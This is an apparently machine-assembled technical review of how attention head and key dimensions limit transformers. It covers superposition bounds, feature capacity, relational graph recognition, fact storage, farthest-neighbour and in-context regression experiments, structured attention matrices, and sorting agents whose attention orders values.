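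The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, extends this idea from perpendicular directions to any set of points. For any m points in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into d dimensions, with d of order (log m)/ε², keeps the squared distance between every two points within a factor of 1 ± ε. Applying the lemma to the origin and the tips of m perpendicular unit vectors gives m vectors of nearly unit length whose dot products are at most 2ε. Random arrangements are close to the best possible. Garg and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that keeping all overlaps below μ takes at least on the order of log m/(μ² log(1/μ)) dimensions, unless μ is very small.

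The Welch bound guarantees that among any m unit vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or more. Shi and colleagues outline a proof that starts from the m × m table of the vectors' dot products. Each vector's product with itself is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal therefore leaves at least m(m − d)/d, spread over the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries. The largest squared overlap is at least the average of these squared entries.

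For 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound is √(49,232/(768 × 49,999)), or about 0.0358, which corresponds to an angle of 88°. As m grows, the bound approaches 1/√d, here 0.0361, which is also the typical overlap of random vectors. A random arrangement is therefore nearly optimal on average. Its worst pair may overlap much more, since the formula for random signs guarantees only that some choice of signs keeps every overlap below 0.24.

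### Reading several features at once

Small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that a model can tell which features are present in a sum of many. Suppose 50,000 features have random directions in 768 dimensions and five of them are present at strength 1. The dot product of the sum with one feature's direction equals that feature's strength plus interference, which has a standard deviation of √(5/768), or about 0.08. A threshold of ½ is six standard deviations away, so it almost always separates present features from absent ones. But for a typical feature, the five largest positive overlaps with other features add up to about 0.7, so if exactly those five others are present, the feature appears to be present too.

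Garg and colleagues ask how wide the vectors must be to rule out such failures completely. The designer chooses a direction and a probe vector for each of m features. For every input with at most k nonzero features, each of size at most 1, the dot product of the model's vector with each probe must be within ε of that feature's value. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough for a fixed ε. If all overlaps are below ε/k, the total interference from k features is below ε, and the random construction achieves such overlaps with d = (4k²/ε²) ln m.

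Any method that uses one fixed linear map needs nearly this much, at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k). Shi and colleagues state this bound for a fixed ε below ½, k of at least 2 and at most order log m, and m large enough. The proof uses the table of dot products between all probes and all feature directions. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Alon's theorem implies that if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some probe picks up at least 2k other features this strongly. At least k of them interfere with the same sign, and an input with exactly k of these same-sign features produces an error above ε.

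The requirement is much weaker if the reading only has to succeed with high probability on a combination chosen independently of the directions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of order k log m is then enough for random directions. The two formulas give these sufficient widths for 50,000 features and an error below ½, with no added noise:

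| Features present at once | Width for every combination | Width for one given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,330 | 645 |
| 10 | 17,300 | 1,290 |
| 20 | 69,200 | 2,580 |

In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a Gaussian estimate of the interference closely matched the actual failure rate when failures were rare. The more relevant guarantee for a language model depends on its inputs. Vompa points out that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, which makes each easier to read when both are present, but that a model may also need to handle exceptions such as "Christmas in July". The high-probability result also does not automatically apply to trained directions, because they are not random.

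Sparse optimisation finds the feature values that would produce the observed vector and have the smallest sum of absolute values, instead of taking one dot product per feature. For suitable directions, including random ones, it recovers every combination of k features exactly with a width of order k log(m/k), which is linear in k apart from the logarithmic factor. The width needed therefore depends on the decoder as well as the features.

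A single attention layer cannot run such a search on a token's vector, because it reads the vector through the linear maps W_Q, W_K and W_V. A neuron applies a bias and an activation function to its linear reading, but Garg and colleagues prove that this does not significantly increase the number of features it can reliably distinguish. Several layers together may distinguish more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding algorithms, so they could store features too densely for a linear probe to read.

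Whether a probe appears to find a feature also depends on how researchers score it. In the example with five features present out of 50,000, each feature occurs in one input in 10,000, so its variance is about 0.0001. The squared interference averages 0.0065, 65 times as large. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the case where features are independent and have equal variance. Under it, even the best linear readout explains at most d/m of the total variance, or 1.5 per cent here. A researcher who judged the readout by variance explained might conclude that the features were missing, even though a threshold on the same readings would find nearly all of them.

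Probes can also separate features whose directions are far from perpendicular, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are only 45° apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two features without interference. Garg and colleagues construct cases where all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear reading still works at a width of order k² log m. These cases need longer vectors. If every direction and probe has a length close to 1, accurate reading requires the directions to be further apart. The angles between feature directions are therefore not enough to determine how much the features interfere.

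### Each feature's share of the dimensions

A formula that Shi and colleagues trace to Scherlis and colleagues (2022) measures how the available dimensions divide among features. If feature i has direction wᵢ, its capacity is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. For three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔, so the three add up to the two available dimensions. In general, the capacities add up to at most d. If 50,000 features share 768 dimensions, their average capacity is at most 0.015.

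The formula depends only on geometry, so the three arrows each have capacity ⅔ whether their features occur one at a time, when a simple nonlinear step reads them perfectly, or all together, when they cancel. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, with two features that point in opposite directions along a line and have capacity ½ each. If each feature is present independently one time in a hundred, the best linear readout explains half of its variance, but replacing negative readings with zero raises this to about 99 per cent. A feature's capacity also does not show whether the model uses it.

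Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when sharing dimensions is the best allocation in a simplified model with independent features and a quadratic objective. It depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features of intermediate importance can receive a fraction of a dimension if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, while below 3 each feature gets a full dimension or none. A feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength has a kurtosis above 3 if it is present in less than about 21 per cent of inputs or more than about 79 per cent. In this model, rare features can therefore share dimensions even when there is room to give some of them their own.

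### From features to relations

Attention also has to use the relations between items, such as which capital belongs to which country. Adler formalises this as relational graph recognition. Each of m items has a fixed embedding of length d, and m′ arrows from one item to another represent the relations. Given any subset of the items as context, a single attention layer must determine whether an arrow connects each ordered pair in that subset. The weights can depend on the arrows but must work for all contexts. In the main version, the layer reports an arrow if at least one head's score for the pair exceeds a threshold.

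The question is how large the total key dimension D_K must be to handle every possible set of m′ arrows. A lower bound follows from counting. The query and key matrices of all the heads together contain 2dD_K weights. If each weight has b bits, there are at most 2^(2bdD_K) different settings, ignoring the threshold. There are m(m − 1) possible arrows, so the number of ways to choose m′ of them is the binomial coefficient (m(m − 1) choose m′), and each choice needs its own setting. The base-2 logarithm of this coefficient is at least m′ log₂(m(m − 1)/m′), so

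D_K ≥ (m′/2bd) · log₂(m(m − 1)/m′),

or Ω((m′/d) log(m²/m′)) for a fixed number of bits. Increasing d lowers the requirement because each unit of key dimension comes with 2d weights. With 50,000 items, one arrow from each, d = 768 and 8 bits per weight, D_K must be at least 64. Adler proves the same bound without assuming a number of bits, provided the weights and embeddings have bounded size and the scores stay a fixed distance from the threshold. It also applies when each head uses a softmax.

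The count includes only the query and key weights, so it assumes that the embeddings do not depend on the arrows. Adler writes that the lower bounds still apply to learned embeddings, but this holds only if training does not adjust the embeddings to the relations. Otherwise the m embeddings, rather than the attention weights, could store the relations. Each embedding would contain a short code for its own item and another for its target. A single head could then match one item's target code with another item's own code, using key and embedding dimensions that both grow only as log m.

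### Where interference enters

Adler's constructions give each item a signature, a random key of +1 and −1 entries like those described earlier. An item's query is the signature of its target. If d = m, each item can have its own coordinate, and the rows of W_K and W_Q can list the signatures. One head with d_k of order log m is enough when every item has a single target.

When d is smaller than m, the embeddings overlap, and a head can no longer select one item's signature exactly. Adler builds W_Q by multiplying each item's embedding with its target's signature and summing the products. An item's query is then the correct signature plus a small amount of every other signature the head stores. Each of these extra signatures is weighted by the overlap between the item's embedding and the embedding that signature was multiplied with, which is about 1/√d. The keys contain the same kind of interference.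 If a head stores B relations, the interference in each entry of a query or key is about √(B/d).

The score multiplies queries by keys, so it also multiplies their interference. Over d_k entries, the unwanted products add up to about (B/d)√d_k, while the correct signal is d_k. The signal stays clearly larger only if d_k is at least on the order of (B/d)². For this to hold for all pairs of items, d_k must grow by a further factor of log m.

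A single head has to store all m relations, so B = m. Dividing the relations among m/d heads reduces B to d:

| Number of heads | Relations per head | Key dimension per head | Total key dimension D_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | (m/d)² log m | (m/d)² log m |
| m/d | d | log m | (m/d) log m |

For 50,000 items and d = 768, m/d is about 65, so a single head needs about 65 times the total key dimension that multiple heads need, up to constants. Multiple heads need less because each head adds up interference from fewer relations. The advantage cannot come from attending to several targets at once, since each item has only one target. Dividing the relations among many more heads would waste dimensions, because each head still needs enough dimensions to keep its signatures distinct.

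The version with several heads matches the lower bound up to a constant, and Adler's experiments on small trained layers broadly follow its scaling. If items can have several targets, the construction divides the arrows into groups of at most d, so that no two arrows in a group share a source or a target, and assigns each group to a head. This requires a D_K of order (m′/d + Δ) log m, where Δ is the largest number of arrows into or out of any item.

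With a softmax, the construction needs an extra factor of log m. After the usual division by √d_k, the gap between the correct score and the others grows only as √d_k, and it must be large enough to outweigh all the other items in the context combined. The heads that do not store a given relation also spread some weight over the context, so the guarantee requires the context length to be at least proportional to the number of heads. Adler leaves open whether the extra factor is necessary. Even with it, the construction with several heads has the advantage when m/d is large compared with log m.

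Adler notes that the requirement for one head applies only to this type of construction. A head with d_k = d needs no signatures if W_Q W_Kᵀ is the sum, over all relations, of the outer product of the source's and target's embeddings. The correct pair scores about 1, and the interference from the other relations is about √m/d. Ignoring logarithms, this works for up to about d² relations, which is also the most the counting bound allows when D_K = d. A single head of the same size that uses signatures handles only about d^1.5, so small heads are not always better at storing relations. But one head's comparison is a single d × d matrix however large d_k is, so a layer that must store many more than d² relations needs several heads.

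### Known items and arbitrary vectors

These results seem to conflict with the nearest-neighbour bounds, which show that even large numbers of low-rank heads cannot replace one full-rank head. The difference lies in the inputs, because in Adler's task the m items are known before anyone sets the weights. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a projection into order log m dimensions can keep a fixed list of m points apart, so a small head loses little of the information it needs. Adler's task is hard because the pairings are arbitrary, so the weights have to store a lot of information, but several heads can share that storage.

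Nearest-neighbour search requires almost no stored information, because the full-rank head only needs a multiple of the identity matrix. But the vectors can point in any direction, including directions that differ only in what a low-rank head's projection discards. The number of clearly distinct directions in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Treating them all as known items would make log m proportional to d, so a head sized to log m would no longer be small. The best division into heads depends on whether a layer mostly retrieves learned associations or compares new vectors, and a language model plausibly does both.

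### Facts stored in the values

Adler's analysis covers only where a head attends. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) includes the values as well and studies how an attention layer stores facts. Each fact is a triple such as "Astrid born_in Singapore", and a single layer without a feed-forward network must predict the object from the subject and predicate.

Wong represents a database as a three-dimensional table with a 1 for each true combination of subject, predicate and object, and measures its size by tensor rank. The rank is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to the database's table, where each entry of a simple table is the product of one number for the subject, one for the predicate and one for the object. Regularities make the rank smaller than the number of facts. The rank is at most the number of different predicate-object pairs in the database or the number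 of different subject-object pairs, whichever is smaller. An example database with eight facts about three people and two countries has a bound of six and a rank of five.

The layer's outputs for all pairs of subject and predicate form a table of the same kind. Wong proves that the table's rank is at most d + h · d_v · |Q|, where h is the number of heads, d_v is the length of each head's value vectors and |Q| is the number of predicates. As a practical estimate of capacity, Wong uses d + h · d_v, a lower limit that is assumed, not proved. Neither formula includes the key dimension.

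Part of Wong's example shows why. A single head gives equal weight to the subject and the predicate, which is possible even if W_Q and W_K contain only zeros. Each token contributes these scores through the value and output matrices:

| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

Averaging the two tokens' rows gives the correct answer for all six combinations. For "Astrid lives_in", the averages are 1 for Malaysia and 0 for Singapore. For "Bernard lives_in", they are 1 and 2, so Bernard's row outweighs the predicate's. The table has rank 2, although the facts about the two predicates together have tensor rank 3.

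Wong tested the estimate by training small layers on 3,947 combinations of a random database and a layer design. The databases had up to 200 facts each, and the layers had embedding dimensions of at most 6 and up to four heads. When the most likely object counted as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank bound of 80. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 for the correct object reduced the ratio of the database's rank bound to the layer's estimated rank to between one and two. At 0.99, the layers could not memorise even databases with rank bounds below their own estimated rank, possibly because they needed longer training. The estimate therefore ranks layers by capacity better than it predicts how many facts they can hold.

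Wong also varied the key and value dimensions separately. The attention layer has 2hd(d_k + d_v) weights, so moving a dimension from queries and keys to values does not change the total. At the 0.95 threshold, every such move raised average accuracy. Increasing d_k alone helped when d_v was small, which the estimate does not explain. When d_v was larger, increasing d_k helped less and sometimes hurt slightly.

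The task favours this result because the context contains only two tokens and both are relevant. A head that must find one subject among thousands of tokens needs queries and keys that can tell them apart, which is the problem Adler studies. Wong leaves open whether reducing d_k would harm language models on other tasks. The finding supports choosing the two dimensions separately, but does not show that models in general should have smaller keys.

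The example is also hard to interpret, even though its numbers are simple. No entry in the table corresponds to the fact that Astrid lives in Malaysia, because that answer comes from the row for "lives_in", with Astrid contributing nothing. Wong argues that when a layer's rank exceeds the database's, infinitely many weight settings produce the same facts, and expects many of them to spread one predicate's facts over several heads. Spare dimensions could therefore make stored facts harder to locate.

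## Experiments that find the smallest dimension a task needs

A proof can show that a head of a given size is too small, but it rarely gives the size at which trained models start to succeed. To find that size, researchers train many models that differ only in size and record which solve the task. On some tasks each head has to be about as wide as the data, while on others the best models have many heads of about ten dimensions each.

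### Finding the farthest point

Amsel and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, on a variant of nearest-neighbour search. Each input was a set of 16 random points on the unit sphere in 64 dimensions, and for each point the model had to output the one farthest from it. Finding the nearest point would have been too easy, since every point is nearest to itself. Each run used 100,000 batches of 256 newly generated inputs, so the models could not succeed by memorising examples. For most designs, they report the best of five runs.

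The usual d/h rule gives one head with d_k = 64, two with d_k = 32, and so on. Amsel and colleagues also trained models with 8 or 64 times that many heads. Among one-layer models, only those with d_k = 64 learned the task accurately. Those with d_k = 32 failed even with 128 heads, which together had 64 times as many query and key weights as a single full-rank head.

The lower bounds for plain nearest-neighbour search do not rule out heads of half the full rank at this size. The experiment therefore suggests that full rank is needed in more cases than those proofs cover, although it cannot show whether no suitable weights exist or training failed to find them.

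A small example shows why two half-size heads are a poor substitute for one full-size head. The farthest point is the one with the lowest dot product with the query point, and a dot product in 64 dimensions is a sum of 64 terms. Suppose one head sees the first 32 terms and another sees the rest:

| Candidate | First 32 terms | Last 32 terms | Full dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
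| B | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| C | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

A is the farthest point, but the first head picks B and the second picks C. The layer then adds up what the heads retrieved, so the result does not include A. A full-rank head adds the two parts before the softmax, so it picks A.

Adding layers helped the narrow heads, but they still did clearly worse than full-rank heads, even with more parameters. Amsel and colleagues also tried giving the models position encodings, although the order of the points is irrelevant to the task. Adding the encodings to the token vectors, as is usual, did not help narrow heads. Attaching them as extra coordinates did not help one-layer models either, but it greatly improved three-layer models. This fits the majority-voting construction, which needs spare coordinates to count votes. A larger embedding dimension can therefore partly compensate for narrow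 heads if later layers can use the extra coordinates.

In two-layer models with 64 times the usual number of heads, full-rank heads stayed accurate as the researchers increased the number of points, while narrow heads became less accurate. This fits their conjecture about long inputs but is weak evidence for it, because the conjecture covers all possible weights at any depth and the experiment tested only the weights that training found in two layers.

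### Regression inside the prompt

In farthest-neighbour search, the data and the embeddings both have 64 dimensions, so the results do not show which of the two a head has to match. In-context linear regression separates the two. Each prompt uses a new random hidden vector w and lists inputs with their answers, where each answer is the dot product of the input with w. The model has to work out w from the prompt and answer for a new input. For example, if (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −1, then w is (2, −1), and the answer for (3, 1) is 5.

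*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* tests this task on six-layer transformers with eight heads. A learned linear layer first maps each input to the embedding dimension, which can be much larger than the input dimension. Across a range of model sizes, the error stayed high until d_k was nearly as large as the input dimension, and beyond that point the models were accurate. The heads needed enough dimensions to compare inputs along every direction in which the inputs vary, but they did not need full rank, since with eight heads d_k is only an eighth of d. Under the d/h rule, meeting this requirement makes the whole model wide. For inputs with 64 dimensions, a model with eight heads needs an embedding dimension of about 512.

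Using fewer heads makes each head larger without adding parameters. In a talk, Amsel and colleagues described rerunning the published code of an earlier study of this task and changing only the number of heads. With the same number of parameters, the models got worse as more heads reduced d_k from 48 to 3.

### Full rank at a lower cost

Structured matrices, which have fewer free parameters than entries, can avoid the trade-off between wide heads and many heads. One type, block tensor train, mixes the coordinates in two rounds. With d = 256, it can divide the coordinates into 16 groups of 16 and mix them within each group. It then forms new groups, each with one coordinate from every old group, and mixes again. Every output can then depend on every input, and the matrix can have full rank.

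The smallest version of this takes 8,192 parameters per head at d = 256. An ordinary head with d_k = 32 uses 16,384 for a matrix of rank at most 32, and an unrestricted matrix would need 65,536.

In one comparison in *Customizing the Inductive Biases*, standard attention with eight heads did not learn the regression task even at d = 512. A model with a single full-rank head learned it at d = 512, and a model with eight block-tensor-train heads needed only d = 256. Rank cannot be the whole explanation, because a single standard head also has full rank at d = 256 but did not learn the task at that width. Having several full-rank heads also seems to help. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the single-head model may just have learned more slowly at d = 256.

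The structured heads also had lower error for the same amount of computation. In a timing test on small models, they took about 1.35 times as long to train as standard attention but were still more accurate after the same training time.

The results on language are different. The researchers trained six-layer models to predict web text one character at a time, with d between 256 and 768 and d_k = 64. They used structured matrices to compare distant tokens along fewer dimensions than nearby ones. Their method divides the sequence into halves, quarters and so on, down to 128 blocks. It compares tokens in different halves along 32 dimensions, and tokens in the same smallest block along all 64. By the paper's formula, this takes about 60 per cent of the operations that standard attention uses to compute its scores.

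These models reached a lower loss than standard attention for the same computation, at every width tested. The gain came from using fewer dimensions where they were less useful, and the researchers write that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck. Their experiments support this only for the average loss of small models. A few heads or rare passages could still need more dimensions to compare tokens without noticeably changing that average.

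### Recognising stored relations

In *On the Capacity of Self-Attention*, Adler (2025) tested the theory of relational graph recognition by training single attention layers. In the main experiments, each of m items has one arrow to a target item, and the layer must learn all m arrows. The items' embeddings are fixed random vectors of length 1, so training can store the arrows only in the query and key weights. These layers have no softmax and no values, and they learn the threshold for reporting an arrow.

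Each test gives the layer 16 items, about half of which have their target among the other items. Only about eight of the 240 ordered pairs have an arrow, so a layer that never predicted an arrow would still be right for 97 per cent of pairs. Adler therefore scores layers by F1 rather than accuracy. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are predicted, and it is zero for a layer that predicts none. The minimal total key dimension is the smallest D_K at which the average F1, usually over ten runs, reaches 0.99 for at least one number of heads.

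As D_K increased, F1 rose sharply within a narrow range, so the layers had a fairly clear minimum size. Across the tested combinations of m and d, this minimum followed

D_K ≈ 1.19 · m log₂ m / d,

with an R² of 0.944, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Three settings with d = 16 needed more than the formula predicts. Adler's construction assumes that d is large compared with log m, which is doubtful in those cases. Leaving them out changes the constant to 0.966 and raises R² to 0.992.

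For 512 items and d = 32, m/d is 16 and log₂ m is 9, so the two fits predict a D_K of about 171 and 139. Adler reports a head size of 9 at the minimum in this setting. The tested numbers of heads were powers of two, so the total must have been 9 times a power of two, such as 72, 144 or 288. Sixteen heads give 144, close to the second prediction. This also helps confirm that the logarithm is base 2, which Adler states only for a later fit. With natural logarithms, the predictions would be 119 and 96, neither close to a possible total.

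The best number of heads grew roughly linearly with m/d. Adler's fit is 1.65 · m/d − 6.64, or about 20 heads for the same example. At the minimum D_K, the heads in the main experiments had between 5 and 24 dimensions, with a median of 11, so larger problems mostly required more heads rather than wider ones. A single head often failed at every D_K tested, including for 256 items with d = 32.

To isolate the logarithm, Adler kept m/d at 8 while increasing the number of items from 128 to 4,096. The formula predicts that going from 512 to 4,096 items raises the required D_K by only a third, and the measured minimum also grew slowly over that range. Giving the layer 32 items at a time instead of 16 made little difference.

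Adler also varied the number of arrows per item from 1 to 16, with m = 128 items and d = 32. The minimum D_K was about 0.46 · (m′/d) · log₂ m, where m′ is the total number of arrows. With one arrow per item, this formula gives 13, while the main fit gives 33. The constants are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that the required key dimension rises with the number of arrows and falls as the embedding dimension grows.

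### A test with GPT-2's embeddings

These experiments leave out much of a real transformer. Adler also trained a complete transformer block, with a softmax, values and a small feed-forward network, using 6,144 fixed token embeddings from GPT-2 (d = 768). Each item again has one target, which the block must learn during training. The context lists 16 pairs of items, each represented at a single position by the sum of its two embeddings. Given an item, the block must recall its target, find the pair that contains the target, and output the other member of that pair.

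Splitting the same D_K among several heads raised accuracy substantially, even though the block needs to attend to only one position in the context. Four or eight heads usually worked best, but at D_K = 64, eight heads had only eight dimensions each and could do worse than fewer heads. Models with enough heads reached nearly perfect accuracy at a D_K of about 512.

The formula from the simpler layers would give about 120 for this number of items and this embedding dimension. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the gap does not refute the formula, but it does suggest that the formula should not be used to choose the size of a real attention layer. The test suggests that several heads also help under more realistic conditions, but it covers only one combination of m and d, so it cannot show how the required D_K scales.

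### Why the best head size differs

Narrow heads fail at farthest-neighbour search but work best for recognising stored relations, because only the second task divides neatly among heads. A layer that stores 512 relations can assign 32 to each of 16 heads. The head responsible for an item can identify its target alone, and the other heads need only produce low scores. This division also reduces interference.

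Farthest-neighbour search has no such parts, because every choice depends on a sum over all 64 coordinates and the heads cannot combine their partial sums before the softmax. The points are also new each time, unlike Adler's fixed items. In-context regression has the same difficulty, since every prompt has new inputs and a new hidden vector.

Increasing d_k does not always help a model that has too little capacity. In the graph task of Tesfaye et al., varying only d_k with one head would never reach a sufficient size for graphs with cycles, although two narrow heads are enough. The smallest sufficient dimension therefore depends on the number of heads and layers as well as on the task.

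### When a larger model does worse

It also applies to a particular way of training. In Adler's test with GPT-2 embeddings, single-head models improved when D_K rose from 64 to 128. At 256 and above, many runs collapsed and gave the same answer to every question, while the others levelled off at about 81 per cent accuracy. A lack of capacity cannot explain the collapse, because a head with 256 dimensions can do anything that a head with 128 can by setting the extra query and key weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Training failed to find good solutions that the larger models could represent.

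Amsel and colleagues saw a similar problem with depth. Their five-layer models with the standard number of parameters per layer did so poorly that the researchers suspected the models were hard to train.

Failures in small models are harder to interpret. For 512 items and d = 32, the counting argument rules out a D_K below about 9 if each weight has 8 bits, while the trained layers apparently needed 144. Weights that solve the task may exist for some values of D_K between these two. Adler acknowledges that training may not find solutions as compact as the theoretical construction.

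The measured minimum also depends on the criterion for success. Adler requires a high average over several runs, which identifies sizes at which training succeeds reliably. Amsel and colleagues take the best of five runs, which is more lenient and comes closer to testing whether training can succeed at all. The single-head GPT-2 models would score very differently under the two criteria, because some collapsed and others did fairly well.

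### What the successful models learned

A high score also doesn't show how a model solves the task. Amsel and colleagues examined the weights of their successful one-layer models and found that W_Q W_Kᵀ was very close to −c times the identity matrix, with c above 1,000. This is almost the solution from their proof, with a minus sign because the target is the farthest point instead of the nearest. The finding does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the queries and keys, because they measured the product of the two matrices.

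The minus sign in this matrix gives each point its lowest score with itself, because a point's dot product with itself is 1, the highest possible. The multiplier c has to be large because random points in 64 dimensions have similar dot products. Among 15 candidates, the dot products for the farthest and second-farthest points typically differ by only about 0.06. With c = 1, the softmax would give those two points almost equal weights. With c = 1,000, the difference becomes about 7.5 after division by √64, and the farthest point gets about 1,800 times the weight of the second-farthest.

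Amsel and colleagues found this pattern in one-layer models with 1 to 64 full-rank heads, so extra heads did not prevent a simple solution. Three-layer models with one full-rank head gave similar results. But models with several layers and several heads seem to have learned a different strategy, which the researchers describe as less interpretable. All these models had the same embedding dimension and full-rank heads, and one cannot tell from their scores which strategy they learned.

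The evidence that this other strategy is hard to interpret is limited. The researchers compared the weights with one known solution, and weights that match it poorly may still have another simple description. Even so, in this case, having more layers and heads than the task required made the model harder to interpret.

Adler's results provide weaker evidence about the mechanism. The minimum D_K grows as the signature construction predicts, but the counting bound shows that it must grow at least this fast for any method that stores the arrows in the query and key weights, so a layer using another efficient method could produce the same curve. With 16 arrows per item, the trained layers succeeded with slightly less total key dimension than the construction is calculated to need, so either that calculation is too high or training found a method that needs less.

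## What dimensions beyond the minimum added in the sorting experiment

In the farthest-neighbour models, the same embedding dimension could produce a readable solution or a less readable one, depending on the number of layers and heads. Bhalla and colleagues instead kept one head and varied the embedding dimension from 2 to 128, training 475 small transformers to sort lists. They found that attention became more orderly as the dimension increased well beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving. They conclude that larger dimensions strengthen a structured internal representation of the task and make the models easier to interpret.

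### The task and the agents

Each list contains the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, in random order. At every step the model, or agent, swaps two neighbouring numbers and then receives the new list. For example, an agent can turn the shorter list 2 4 1 3 into 2 1 4 3, then 1 2 4 3, then 1 2 3 4. The agent receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 4 is larger than 3, so it has to learn the order from its rewards.

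Bhalla and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. An agent receives a reward of 1 for the swap that completes the sorting and a penalty of 0.001 for every other swap. An attempt ends when the list is in order or after 1,000 swaps.

Each agent has an embedding layer, one attention head and a linear layer, with no feed-forward network. The key dimension equals the embedding dimension, so the head is always full-rank. The agents use a causal mask, so the researchers examined the last row of the attention pattern.

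A swap is correct if the left number is larger than the right one. Every correct swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by one, and every incorrect swap raises it by one. An agent that makes only correct swaps therefore always sorts the list in the fewest possible steps, whichever correct swaps it picks. Each incorrect swap adds two steps, which lowers the final reward by about 2 per cent because the reward is discounted by 1 per cent per step. The reward therefore discourages incorrect swaps slightly, but it doesn't favour one correct swap over another.

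### Three measurements

Sorting accuracy is the share of all possible lists for which the agent's swap is correct. There are 720 lists of length 6 and 40,320 of length 8. An agent that swaps at random scores about 50 per cent, because on average half of the neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order.

The second metric, global order encoding, is the share of pairs in which the larger number also has the larger value in the last attention row. For the list 3 1 2, a row of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correctly ranks 3 above both other numbers but wrongly ranks 1 above 2, so it scores two out of three. A row unrelated to the numbers would score about 50 per cent.

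The third metric measures how often a rule predicts the agent's swap. The rule ranks neighbouring pairs by how much the attention value drops from left to right, and predicts that the agent will swap the pair with the largest drop. The top-1 score is the share of lists for which this prediction is right, and the top-2 score is the share for which the agent swaps one of the two pairs with the largest drops.

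Together, the last two metrics describe a simple method in which the attention row lays out the numbers by size and the output layer swaps the neighbours furthest out of order.

### What changed with width

At length 6, with the longest training (10 million steps), accuracy levelled off very close to 100 per cent at an embedding dimension of about 6. Order agreement and agreement with the swap rule both rose until about 30. Order agreement then levelled off at 87 per cent, so about two of the 15 pairs in the row were out of order. Dimensions 7 to 30 were therefore not needed for accuracy, but attention was more orderly with them. Increasing the dimension further, up to 128, changed little.

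| | Length 6 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents above dimension 16 with perfect accuracy | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Order agreement after levelling off | 87% | 78% (accurate agents only) |
| Swap rule, top 1 (accurate agents) | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Swap rule, top 2 (accurate agents) | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The length-8 results are harder to interpret because most agents failed to reach perfect accuracy. The less accurate ones had an order agreement of only 57 per cent and a top-2 score of 54.1 per cent. (For the accurate ones, a figure caption gives an order agreement of over 80 per cent, not 78.)

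Too little training probably explains many of these failures. Random swaps produce the sorted list about once in 40,320 steps at length 8, compared with once in 720 at length 6. An untrained agent would therefore find the main reward only about 50 times in 2 million steps. Extending training from 2 million to 10 million steps raised average accuracy at length 8 from 74.3 to 90.7 per cent. At length 6, agents trained for 10 million steps did no better on average than those trained for 1 million.

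Bhalla and colleagues also describe a failure common in low-dimensional agents, the "local greedy trap". They say the agent swaps the most obviously wrong neighbouring pair and does not account for the fact that fixing a larger misplacement may require a temporary increase in local disorder. They report that this failure became rarer as the dimension grew, and they take it as a sign that the failing agents had no representation of the overall order.

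This explanation does not fit the task well. An agent that keeps swapping any neighbouring pair in the wrong order sorts every list in the fewest possible steps, so being greedy cannot stop it from succeeding. This is true even though a correct swap can increase the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. For example, swapping 4 and 1 in 2 4 1 3 gives 2 1 4 3, which has two such pairs instead of one. Swapping the most obviously wrong pair is also what the successful agents supposedly do. An inaccurate agent, by definition, sometimes swaps two neighbours that were already in the right order, so its problem is telling which of the two is larger.

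### How many dimensions the method needs

Two dimensions are enough to hold the ordering. Let the embedding of each number v be (v, 0), the embedding of the last position (0, 1), and the embedding of every other position (0, 0). The last token's vector is then (v, 1), where v is its own value. If W_Q keeps only the second coordinate and W_K only the first, the last token's query is 1 and every token's key is its value. For the list 2 4 1 3, the unscaled scores in the last row are therefore 2, 4, 1 and 3. The softmax preserves their order, so order agreement in that row is 100 per cent for every list.

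The constant keeps the query the same whatever number comes last. Without it, if the embeddings ran from negative to positive values, a small last number would produce a negative query and reverse the whole row.

Training can find an arrangement of this kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-head models with d = d_k = 32 to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They analysed the table of scores between each possible last number, as the query, and every other number, as the key. A single rank-one pattern dominated the table, on average about 620 times as strong as the next, so the models compared tokens almost entirely along one of the 32 available dimensions. The pattern was nearly constant on the query side and rose steadily with the number on the key side, as in the two-dimensional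 construction. Deleting the part of the scores that depends on a token's position left average accuracy at 99.9 per cent.

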